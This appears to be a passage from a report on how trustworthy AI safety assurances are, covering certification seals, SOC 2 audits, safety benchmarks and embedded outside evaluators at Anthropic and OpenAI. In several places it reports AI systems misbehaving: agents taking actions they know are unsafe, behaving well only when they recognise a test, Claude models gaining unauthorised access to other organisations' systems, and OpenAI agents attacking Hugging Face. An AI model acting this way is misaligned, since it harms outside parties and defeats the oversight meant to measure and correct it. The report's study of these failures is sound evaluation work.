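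Among about half a million popular sites, 50 of the 924 with a TRUSTe seal failed SiteAdvisor's tests (5.4%), compared with 2.5% of the sites without one. Untrustworthy sites were about 2.2 times as likely as trustworthy ones to have the seal, so the seal was a mild warning sign, although nearly 95% of the sites that displayed it passed.

The likely reason is adverse selection, which happens when the people keenest to accept an offer are the ones the offerer least wants. In insurance, for example, bad drivers want more cover than good ones. A famous shop gains little from a seal because visitors already trust it, while a site that plans to flood its users with junk mail may gain a lot. If the certifier hardly checks, both can get the seal on the same terms, and the bad site has more reason to pay for it. In Spence's model, schooling sorts workers because it costs the less productive ones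 more. A seal that costs everyone the same but is worth most to the worst applicants can attract them more than the good ones.

TRUSTe also had little reason to be strict, because it earned a fee when it approved a site and nothing when it refused. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and decided that none required any member to change anything. Its earliest members seem to have been better. None of the 28 in January 1998 failed the tests, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006. Edelman had to judge the early members by their later behaviour, which makes this trend less certain.

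TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes rated good sites as untrustworthy. It also said that two of the four bad members Edelman had named were no longer in its programme, and that a third had been on its list by mistake. The first objection has some merit, because TRUSTe's rules concerned privacy policies, and a site could obey them and still send hundreds of emails a week. Edelman, who disclosed a seat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, answered that visitors take a seal as a sign of good conduct in general. A buyer may likewise think "certified" covers more than a SOC 2 auditor examines.

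Adverse selection less clearly affects SOC 2. Large customers commonly demand a report, so careful and careless vendors both have to get one. That would push the likelihood ratio towards 1, but not above it. ISO/IEC 42001 is newer and more often optional, so careless vendors might have more to gain from it, but there seems to be no study of who applies.

### When paid certification works

Edelman also found that BBBOnLine, a seal run by the Better Business Bureau, seemed to do better. Its top annual fee was $7,000, close to TRUSTe's $7,999, but it demanded more of applicants, who had to belong to a local bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and meet about three dozen rules. Only 3 of its 287 members in the sample (1%) failed SiteAdvisor's tests, which gives the seal a likelihood ratio of about 0.4.

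This is thin evidence that stricter certification works. At the general failure rate of 2.5%, about seven members would have failed, so the seal's advantage amounts to four websites and was not statistically significant. Edelman writes that the advantage persisted among more complex sites, those with sign-up forms or downloads, but the estimate in the accompanying table is negative. The strict seal also did badly as a business. Applications piled up, and the bureau eventually closed the programme to newcomers.

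Certification of electrical goods is a more familiar success. Manufacturers pay UL, an American testing company, to certify their appliances, so the same conflict of interest exists. But UL tests the appliance itself against a published standard and sends inspectors to the factory unannounced. If a certified kettle catches fire, the failure is obvious, and it is easy to find out who certified the kettle.

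Paid certification is most likely to work when someone other than the client can discover the certifier's mistakes, and when the certifier then loses more than it earned from the fee. Duflo and colleagues suggest that a few large auditors may be more careful than many small ones because each has a bigger reputation to protect, but they add that recent American history shows this isn't enough without a regulator. SOC 2 does poorly on the first condition because vendors usually show the reports only to customers who agree to keep them confidential. AI safety certification does worse because a buyer may never learn that a filter let through something it should have blocked.

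### Checking a certificate

A badge on a website is only a claim, so a buyer should ask for the full SOC 2 report, or the ISO certificate and its supporting documents.

| What to check | SOC 2 report | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The system description covers the product on sale, and the report covers the areas that matter to the buyer, such as privacy | The scope covers the product, and the "statement of applicability" shows which controls the company left out |
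| Period | Type I gives one date. Type II gives a period, which should have ended recently | The certificate is still valid, and the certifier has made its yearly follow-up visits |
| Exceptions | The auditor's opinion has no reservations, and the vendor can explain any failed tests | The certificate lists no failures, so the buyer has to ask for the audit findings |
| Issuer | The state board lists the CPA firm as licensed, and the firm confirms that it issued the report | The certification body confirms the certificate |
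| Accreditation | The firm has passed a peer review that included SOC 2 work | A national accreditation body lists the certifier for ISO/IEC 42001 in particular |

Scope needs the most care with AI products, because many vendors pass customers' messages to another company's model. A SOC 2 report can leave that company out, in which case the buyer also needs that company's report. Buyers should confirm a certificate using contact details from the state board or the accreditation body, not from the certificate itself.

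A copied report could still pass most of these checks. It would name the right product, cover a recent period, list no exceptions and carry a licensed firm's signature. So buyers should also ask how long the audit took and who prepared the evidence. An auditor can't finish a Type II report covering three months a week after the vendor signs up, unless the vendor already had three months of records.

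Large buyers can also copy the AICPA's method. A bank or a city government may hold SOC 2 reports from dozens of vendors and can search them for sentences that appear in more than one. Shared descriptions of routine tests are normal, but two unrelated companies should not have the same typo in their results.

A small buyer with only one report can pick one control from it and ask the vendor for the supporting record, such as notes from its last exercise in restoring data from a backup. DeepDelver says that its company's security page listed such exercises but that the company had never held one. A vendor that has done the exercise can usually find the notes within a day.

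## What do safety benchmark scores show?

A safety benchmark tests the model itself, unlike a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Testers give the model a fixed set of questions or tasks and count how often it does well. Developers like to advertise the score, and outsiders who can use the model can often repeat the test. But many benchmarks labeled as safety tests mostly measure how capable a model is.

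### How closely safety scores follow general ability

Ren and colleagues, who gave "safetywashing" its narrower meaning, measured this overlap in 26 chat models available by 2024. Their method has three steps:

1. They made a table with a row for each model and a column for each of 12 capability tests, on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test counted for more just because its scores were more spread out.
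2. They reduced each row to one number. Principal component analysis finds the weighting of the 12 tests that spreads the models out the most, which is called the first principal component. If *B* is the table and *PC₁* the list of weights, model *i*'s capability score is (*B* · *PC₁*)ᵢ. The large Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85 and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.
3. They ranked the models by capability score and again by each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

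A Spearman correlation is 100% when two rankings are identical, −100% when one reverses the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. For *n* models it is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, then Σ*d*² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. Someone who knew only the capability ranking could guess the safety ranking fairly well.

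| Benchmark | What a high score means | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises right and wrong in everyday situations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers of the kind people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists prompts designed to get round its safeguards | −31% |
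| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP (cybersecurity) | It lacks knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −86% |

Ren and colleagues call correlations below 40% low and note that pairs of capability tests correlated at 67.5% on average. A fairer comparison is how strongly individual capability tests correlated with the combined score. That score accounted for 71% of the variation among the models, so the typical correlation was roughly the square root of 0.71, or 84%. ETHICS and TruthfulQA are therefore much like ordinary capability tests. TruthfulQA scores also correlated at 83% with the computing power used in training, so a developer could probably have scored higher just by training a bigger model. About half of the benchmarks in the study correlated strongly with capability.

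The high figure for ETHICS makes sense because the test measures whether a model knows what is right. A model could score well on it and still behave badly. MACHIAVELLI measures what the model does, and more capable models did worse on it. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of 40 benchmarks for models that take actions such as sending emails, describes the same gap between knowledge and behaviour. In several of these benchmarks, agents recognised that an action was unsafe and took it anyway.

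### Two scores for the same property

Ren and colleagues' clearest example is calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Calibration is useful to buyers because it helps them decide which answers to check.

Researchers commonly measure calibration in two ways, and lower is better for both. RMS calibration error is the typical gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability the model gave its answer and the result, counted as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. When Ren and colleagues compared chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while RMS calibration error had a 20% correlation.

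The reason is that the Brier score has two parts. For a model that always claims the same confidence, it is:

(accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

The first part is about calibration. The second shrinks as an already fairly accurate model gets more answers right, whatever it claims about its confidence. Two invented models show the effect:

| Model | Accuracy | Claimed confidence | RMS calibration error | Brier score |
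|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 |
| B | 90% | 99% | 0.09 | 0.098 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated and model B is overconfident, yet B has a much better Brier score. A developer could replace A with B, correctly report the improved score, and falsely announce that its model is now better calibrated. The Brier score works well enough for comparing two calibration methods on the same model, because accuracy stays about the same.

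### Do newer models show the same pattern?

The models in the 2024 study are now old, and some were small even by the standards of the time. The closest later test, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Scores on the safety benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability scores than with scores on other benchmarks with the same label. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative, so more capable models tended to do worse. The main patterns held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

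They also examined BBQ, a popular test of social bias. One question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, but it may also just reason badly. BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Ren and colleagues had already complained that Google DeepMind and others reported part of BBQ as a safety result, although BBQ's creators had included that part only for comparison. Two years later, Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy was often the only bias score developers published with a new commercial model.

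Benchmarks with the same label also often gave conflicting results. Many pairs of bias benchmarks had correlations near or below zero, as did many pairs for refusal and for detecting unsafe content. Bias has many forms, so low correlations don't make these bad tests, but a vendor could run several bias benchmarks and advertise only its model's best score.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) got less stable results for AI agents in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. They tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four agent-safety benchmarks and some other measures. In fictional scenarios that tempted models to blackmail someone or leak information, models with more general knowledge tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −44% across 21 models. Across 40 models, the correlation was only −16%. Two of the safety benchmarks also appeared to trade off against each other, with a correlation of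 −64% in the first seven models, but this pattern vanished with 18 models.

The 2024 study covered only 26 models, so a correlation of −31% is hard to tell from zero, though one of 82% is not. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models choose dangerous actions, also found almost no link between safety and general ability, with a correlation of about 10%. It measured ability with a public leaderboard where people vote for the answers they like. Ren and colleagues had examined the same leaderboard as a test of alignment, so even researchers don't agree on which scores measure safety and which measure ability.

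### What the correlation can't tell a buyer

A low correlation with capability doesn't make a safety benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. Random scores would have almost no correlation with capability, but they would have almost none with safety either.

A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general capability. Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, reports that its newest model made false claims 8.3% of the time on a deliberately difficult test, down from 23.4% for the previous model. If that improvement holds up in ordinary use, a hospital that relies on the model will see fewer false statements, whether the improvement came from safety research or from longer training. The cause matters if Moonshot cites the improvement as proof of a strong safety team, because a high correlation means that the improvement may have come from a general gain in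 capability.

The developers with the most computing power may also do the most safety training, which would make capable models score well on safety benchmarks even if capability itself contributed nothing. This can't fully explain the TruthfulQA results, because the correlation between capability and TruthfulQA scores was still 70% among base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into chatbots. It may explain more of the correlation on other benchmarks.

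Buyers also rarely choose between a tiny model and a huge one. Ren and colleagues' sample included both, and such a wide range of ability makes a strong correlation more likely. Wang and colleagues found that among models with similar knowledge scores, safety still differed a good deal between developers. A buyer can therefore compare a model's safety score with those of about equally capable rivals. If the vendor's model is only average in that group, its high score probably reflects its general ability.

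### Faults that most benchmarks share

A benchmark can be independent of capability and still be a poor guide to harm. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading conferences and a preprint server for the word "benchmark" alongside terms such as "safety", "bias" and "privacy". They then recorded how each benchmark defined risk, how it scored models and how it connected the score to real harm. One author coded each benchmark and another checked the result. After 160 benchmarks, new ones stopped revealing new kinds of problem, and the team read 50 more to make sure. This isn't a random sample, and the authors describe their counts as trends and not as precise measurements. The commonest faults were:

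- 89% used a fixed set of test data, and 81% tested only for risks that their designers already knew about.
- 79% relied mainly or entirely on the share of passes and failures. Such a score can treat a rude joke and instructions for making a poison as equal failures. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks graded how serious a failure was, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their grades.
- 68% tested a single exchange. The filters in the talking toys that PIRG tested got worse as the conversation went on, and a benchmark of this kind would have missed that.
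- 66% did not spell out which risks they left out.

Yu and colleagues make ten recommendations, many of them borrowed from engineering. Designers should state what a benchmark leaves out, search for new kinds of failure, and justify their severity ratings. They should also report uncertainty, record the exact versions of the model and the test, and draw on real conversations and the people a failure would hurt.

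One recommendation is to weight failures by how often the situation comes up. On an older benchmark, the model Claude 3 Haiku refused requests for sexual content and requests involving violence or extremism at similar rates, 81% and 85%. But in a large collection of real chatbot conversations, sexual content made up 5.9% of requests and violence or extremism 0.8%. Multiplying each share by the rate at which the model failed to refuse gives, per 1,000 requests of all kinds, about 11.5 failures involving sexual content and 1.2 involving violence or extremism. (A table in the paper's main text swaps some of these figures, but the appendix has them right.) This is only a rough guide because it assumes that users' requests are as hard to handle as the test items.

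Yu and colleagues also suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in real use. That seems right for a determined attacker, who can keep trying. The risk is probably lower than the failure rate for ordinary users, because they seldom send the hostile prompts that make up many benchmarks.

### Models that recognise a test

A benchmark records how a model behaves during a test, and models are getting better at noticing tests. OpenAI's report on its safety tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, called a system card, describes more signs that the model knew it was being tested. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026).

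Suppose a model does something unsafe in 20% of real situations but always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the test items, testers will measure a failure rate of 10%. If the next version recognises 90% of them, the measured rate will fall to 2%. The developer could then report a fivefold improvement in good faith, although users would still meet unsafe behaviour 20% of the time.

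A model that recognises a test may still behave as it otherwise would, so its score isn't necessarily wrong. Testers can compare how the model behaves when it mentions being tested with how it behaves when it doesn't, but this will miss cases where it notices the test without saying so. Testers can also conceal that they are testing, as the US Government Accountability Office did in the chatbot tests it published in November 2026.

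Defences that pass fixed tests often fail against testers who adapt. A buyer should therefore give more weight to a vendor's results if the testers were free to change their approach.

### Compared with what?

Even an accurate score from a sound test means little without something to compare it with. The simplest comparison is with a program that always gives the same answer. In R-Judge, one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues examined, a model reads records of what AI agents did and picks out the unsafe ones. The headline score is F1, which combines the share of flagged records that are actually unsafe with the share of unsafe records caught. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that flags every record scores 2 × 0.527/(1 + 0.527), or 0.69. Five of the 21 models scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

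The program that always answers "unsafe" flags every harmless record too, like the school scanner that rings for every pupil. AgentHarm, another of the benchmarks, gives a model credit for safety whenever a harmful task goes unfinished, even if the model tried and failed. By that measure, the safest of 18 models was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that may have been too weak to finish the tasks. On R-Judge, the same model wrongly labelled 96% of the harmless records unsafe.

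The right comparison also depends on who is making it. A regulator deciding where to look first needs to know the total harm a chatbot could do, while a parent choosing a chatbot needs to know how often it responds inadequately. Yu and colleagues built a trial benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers in distress. They estimated that the potential harm from poor responses about suicide attempts was 14 times as great for an OpenAI model as for an Anthropic model, mainly because many more teenagers use ChatGPT. Both models gave inadequate responses at the same rate, 12.5%.

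Moonshot's new model is a more contentious case. In October 2026 the company released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which, according to the launch post on the Kimi website, is its earlier model K3 with much more training. The company had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) is a fair headline for what Moonshot announced, but a reader could easily conclude that the new model is worse at hacking than the old one. It is far better. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores from Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

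| Model | Share of tasks solved | What the released model's 81% shows by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% | The cuts cost it 9.5 percentage points |
| V4.1-Flash, an open model from the rival company DeepSeek | 85.7% | It is slightly less skilled than another open model |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% | It solves more than twice as many tasks |

Moonshot could just as truthfully have announced that it had doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, which would have sounded more impressive.

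Moonshot said it aimed to avoid extending what freely available models can do. DeepSeek's model is the right comparison for that aim, and by Moonshot's figures the cuts were what achieved it, because the uncut version would have scored higher than DeepSeek's. K3 is the right comparison for a legislator who wants to know whether the release gives attackers a better tool than Moonshot's last one. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls the company's account frank and says it is rare for a company to compare a model with and without such cuts. That seems fair, since Moonshot itself supplied the figures that put its claim in proportion.

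K3.1 Pro's weights, the files needed to run it, became public on November 4, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), so outsiders can test it themselves. In July, the British and American government institutes that test AI models published results for its predecessor, K3, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for leading US models, as Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. That is close to Moonshot's own 33.3% for K3, but the tests were different, so the match may be a coincidence. If the institutes gave K3.1 Pro the same test, they could compare it directly with K3 without relying on Moonshot.

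They could not check the 90.5%, though, because Moonshot released only the version with the cuts. Outsiders can measure how well the new model hacks, but they have to take the company's word for how much the cuts reduced its ability.

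## How much can outside evaluators of AI companies see and publish?

Much of the evidence about the largest AI models, like the evidence for Moonshot's 90.5% figure, never leaves the company. It consists of training records, logs of how staff use unreleased models, and what the engineers know. Outsiders can check a safety claim only if the company lets them see the relevant evidence, and the public learns the result only if those outsiders are free to publish it.

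### Four degrees of access

Anyone can read what a company publishes, and any customer can test its product, as PIRG's testers did with the talking toys. An evaluator usually needs the company's permission to do more than that.

| Access | What an evaluator can check | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Whether the company published what it promised, and whether its conclusion follows from the evidence it gives | Whether that evidence is accurate and complete |
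| The ordinary product | How the released model and its filters respond to a given request | What the model would do without the filters, and how unreleased models behave |
| Special model access, such as unreleased models or a model's raw reasoning | What the model can do at its most capable, and whether its reasoning matches its answers | How the company trained the model, and how closely staff watch it |
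| Work inside the company | Whether staff follow the safety procedures, and whether public reports match internal records | Anything the company withholds, and anything that nobody yet knows how to test |

Four companies gave METR, a Californian non-profit that tests advanced AI models, access to their best internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. None of the companies had the right to approve the published report.

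Until recently, evaluators often got only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, objects to this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Some of the worst dangers may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before customers see it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo cites an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this behaviour, which arose much earlier in development.

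Apollo now works inside OpenAI, so it has a stake in the argument. But the point about procedures is hard to dispute, because talking to a model can't reveal whether anyone reads the alerts it triggers.

### Scorecards

Scorecards of AI companies rely mostly on public documents. Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index awards up to 100 points for disclosures, such as where a developer got its training data. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, after the researchers invited developers to submit reports about themselves. Developers disclosed new information on an average of about 17 of the 100 points.

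A company can therefore raise its score by publishing more, without changing anything about its models. That is reasonable for a transparency index, but it makes the score poor evidence of safety. Scores also depend on which questions the index asks. The 2025 edition changed many of the questions, and the average score fell to about 40.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, tries to grade safety more directly in its AI Safety Index. A panel of experts gives each company letter grades in areas such as risk assessment, and no company got better than a C+ overall in the 2025 editions. The experts work from public documents and companies' answers to a voluntary questionnaire. Publishing more directly helps a company's grade in one area, information sharing. In the other areas, a company that discloses a problem could lose marks while a rival that doesn't mention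 the same problem keeps them.

### METR at Anthropic

Amodei called for "employee-like access" for outside evaluators in September 2026, but it was unclear what this would mean in practice. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving such access to a team from METR (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, and the company cannot veto what they publish, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). However, Anthropic can make them redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), which also reports that they use company equipment and internal tools.

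According to METR, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026. In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used this right and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. A company that can redact a report but not veto it can't suppress an unfavorable verdict, though readers may have to take that verdict on trust.

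METR, an outside evaluator, estimated how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

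The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it. Another expert would probably have agreed with METR on a simple count, but might well disagree about how to interpret this material, and no expert outside the arrangement can see it.

In November, a British House of Commons committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied in a letter on December 4 and refused to give the committee the unredacted report because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off.

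### What readers of the public reports missed

Anthropic regularly publishes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR reviews parts of these reports. The August 2026 report has a long section on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the argument combines several claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about.

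In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because the safeguards or the alignment training had worked. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

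A buyer who sees an accurate headline that outside reviewers agreed with Anthropic might take it as praise for the company's safeguards. The agreement will also go out of date. If a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to do great harm, a more capable model needs a new safety argument, and METR thinks Anthropic's models are improving unusually fast.

The public version also made Anthropic's monitoring for model misbehavior inside the company look stronger than the reviewers thought it was, because Anthropic had left out some examples that lowered their opinion of it.

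Jurkovic and colleagues had much less access than METR's on-site team. They worked only from the internal version of the risk report, under older terms that let Anthropic veto or redact their review, though it did neither. METR's on-site review had freer terms but lost most of its key evidence to redactions, probably because the team learned more confidential information in eleven weeks than a single document contained. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of an evaluator's freedom.

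In the public version of the August report's section on automated research, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but short of a doubling. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the version METR read gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement may well have been true, since Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it left out how close the estimate was to 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

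In an earlier risk report, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Because the models had outgrown most of its tests of autonomy, it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had mistakenly counted one missing answer as a negative one. A single answer may not have mattered much, but readers with only Anthropic's summary would have struggled to spot the error. METR considered the report's evidence inadequate and accepted the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

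A company may also find problems while preparing material for an evaluator. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling transcripts for METR in August found a set that the search had missed, and a scan of this set revealed a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

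### Narrower terms at OpenAI

Sam Altman also promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Two of them have described their terms in some detail, Apollo in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and social media posts, and Transluce, a non-profit research lab, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

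| | METR at Anthropic (November report) | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time inside | Eleven weeks | Four months | Six weeks |
| What the company can keep out of the public report | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models |
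| What the evaluator can disclose about the gaps | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions affect its conclusions, and whether OpenAI declined to confirm something | What access OpenAI refused, and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether they get any further access they request. They will be able to test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish the results. If that model turned out to be deceptive, the full findings would go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but Transluce couldn't tell the public.

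Apollo has a different restriction, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a month. Apollo would need to find this in the logs or get OpenAI to confirm it before publishing it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and how that limited its conclusions, but not what the engineer said.

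Evaluators also need to talk to employees to learn what to look for. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots". By her account, only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't pre-approved. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

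These limits reduce how much a buyer can infer from the arrangement. Full access is a useful signal because a careless company has more to lose by granting it than a careful one does. If the company chooses which records and employees an evaluator sees, it can steer the evaluator away from its worst problems, which removes much of that difference. Giving the evaluator the right to disclose refused requests restores some of the difference.

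Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work. Goodfire will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. That may make the models safer, but it gives outsiders little help in checking OpenAI's claims.

### Permission and independence

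Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has only authority that the company can revoke. The last point is the strongest, because a bank can't remove its supervisor, while Anthropic can stop working with METR whenever it likes. An evaluator that wants to keep its access has a reason to be lenient, even if it takes no money.

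METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It also has other funding, and announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Personal ties are harder to rule out. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties to a company might have to decline to audit it.

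METR does not appear to simply approve what Anthropic writes. It has called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, exposed a counting error, and disclosed that most of its best evidence was missing from its own report. However, it agreed each time that the risk was low. That may well have been right, but it means these reviews don't show what METR would publish, or what Anthropic would do, if METR concluded that a profitable model was too dangerous to keep using.

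Public pledges don't determine how much outside evaluators can see and publish, because companies make them voluntarily and can word them loosely. In September 2026 Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which, by Anthropic's account, companies promised to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its new programme as a way of keeping its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. But a six-week pilot with restricted access and an open-ended stay with unrestricted access could both count as a partnership. Legislators who want the open-ended arrangement would have to specify it in law.

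### Security and trade secrets

Companies have real reasons to limit what evaluators see and publish. Anthropic argues that some of its safety information would help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Every evaluator with access is another possible target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run up charges on public AI models. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but called both incidents near-misses.

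Security is a better reason to make evaluators work on company premises and equipment than to withhold evidence from them. It also doesn't explain every redaction. Anthropic said it redacted parts of the November assessment to protect information that could accelerate its competitors. Withholding that information may serve the public, since faster competitors could make AI more dangerous, but it clearly serves Anthropic too. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason contributed without seeing what Anthropic removed.

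Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety is premature. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and a model with good alignment scores may only have learned to do well on those tests. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence itself, so that other researchers can argue about it and develop standards. This would advance the science more than a trusted evaluator's private judgement, but it would also reveal more information that companies want to protect.

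### Licences and levels of assurance

Governments could license evaluators, as American states license the accountants who issue SOC 2 reports. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that a bill Anthropic had circulated in the US Congress would not require evaluators to be licensed. Licensing could address some of Gyges's objections, because a regulator could turn away evaluators with close ties to a company and punish those who hid a problem. But licensing doesn't guarantee careful work. If Delve's defence is true, licensed firms signed its clients' near-identical reports.

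If Cotra is right about the state of the science, regulators also don't yet know what competence to test for. A demanding exam could shut newcomers out of a field that has few evaluators. It would be easier to license evaluators for independence, because a regulator can find out whether an evaluator owns shares in an AI company or takes its money. Anthropic itself thinks evaluators should not hold equity in the companies they evaluate.

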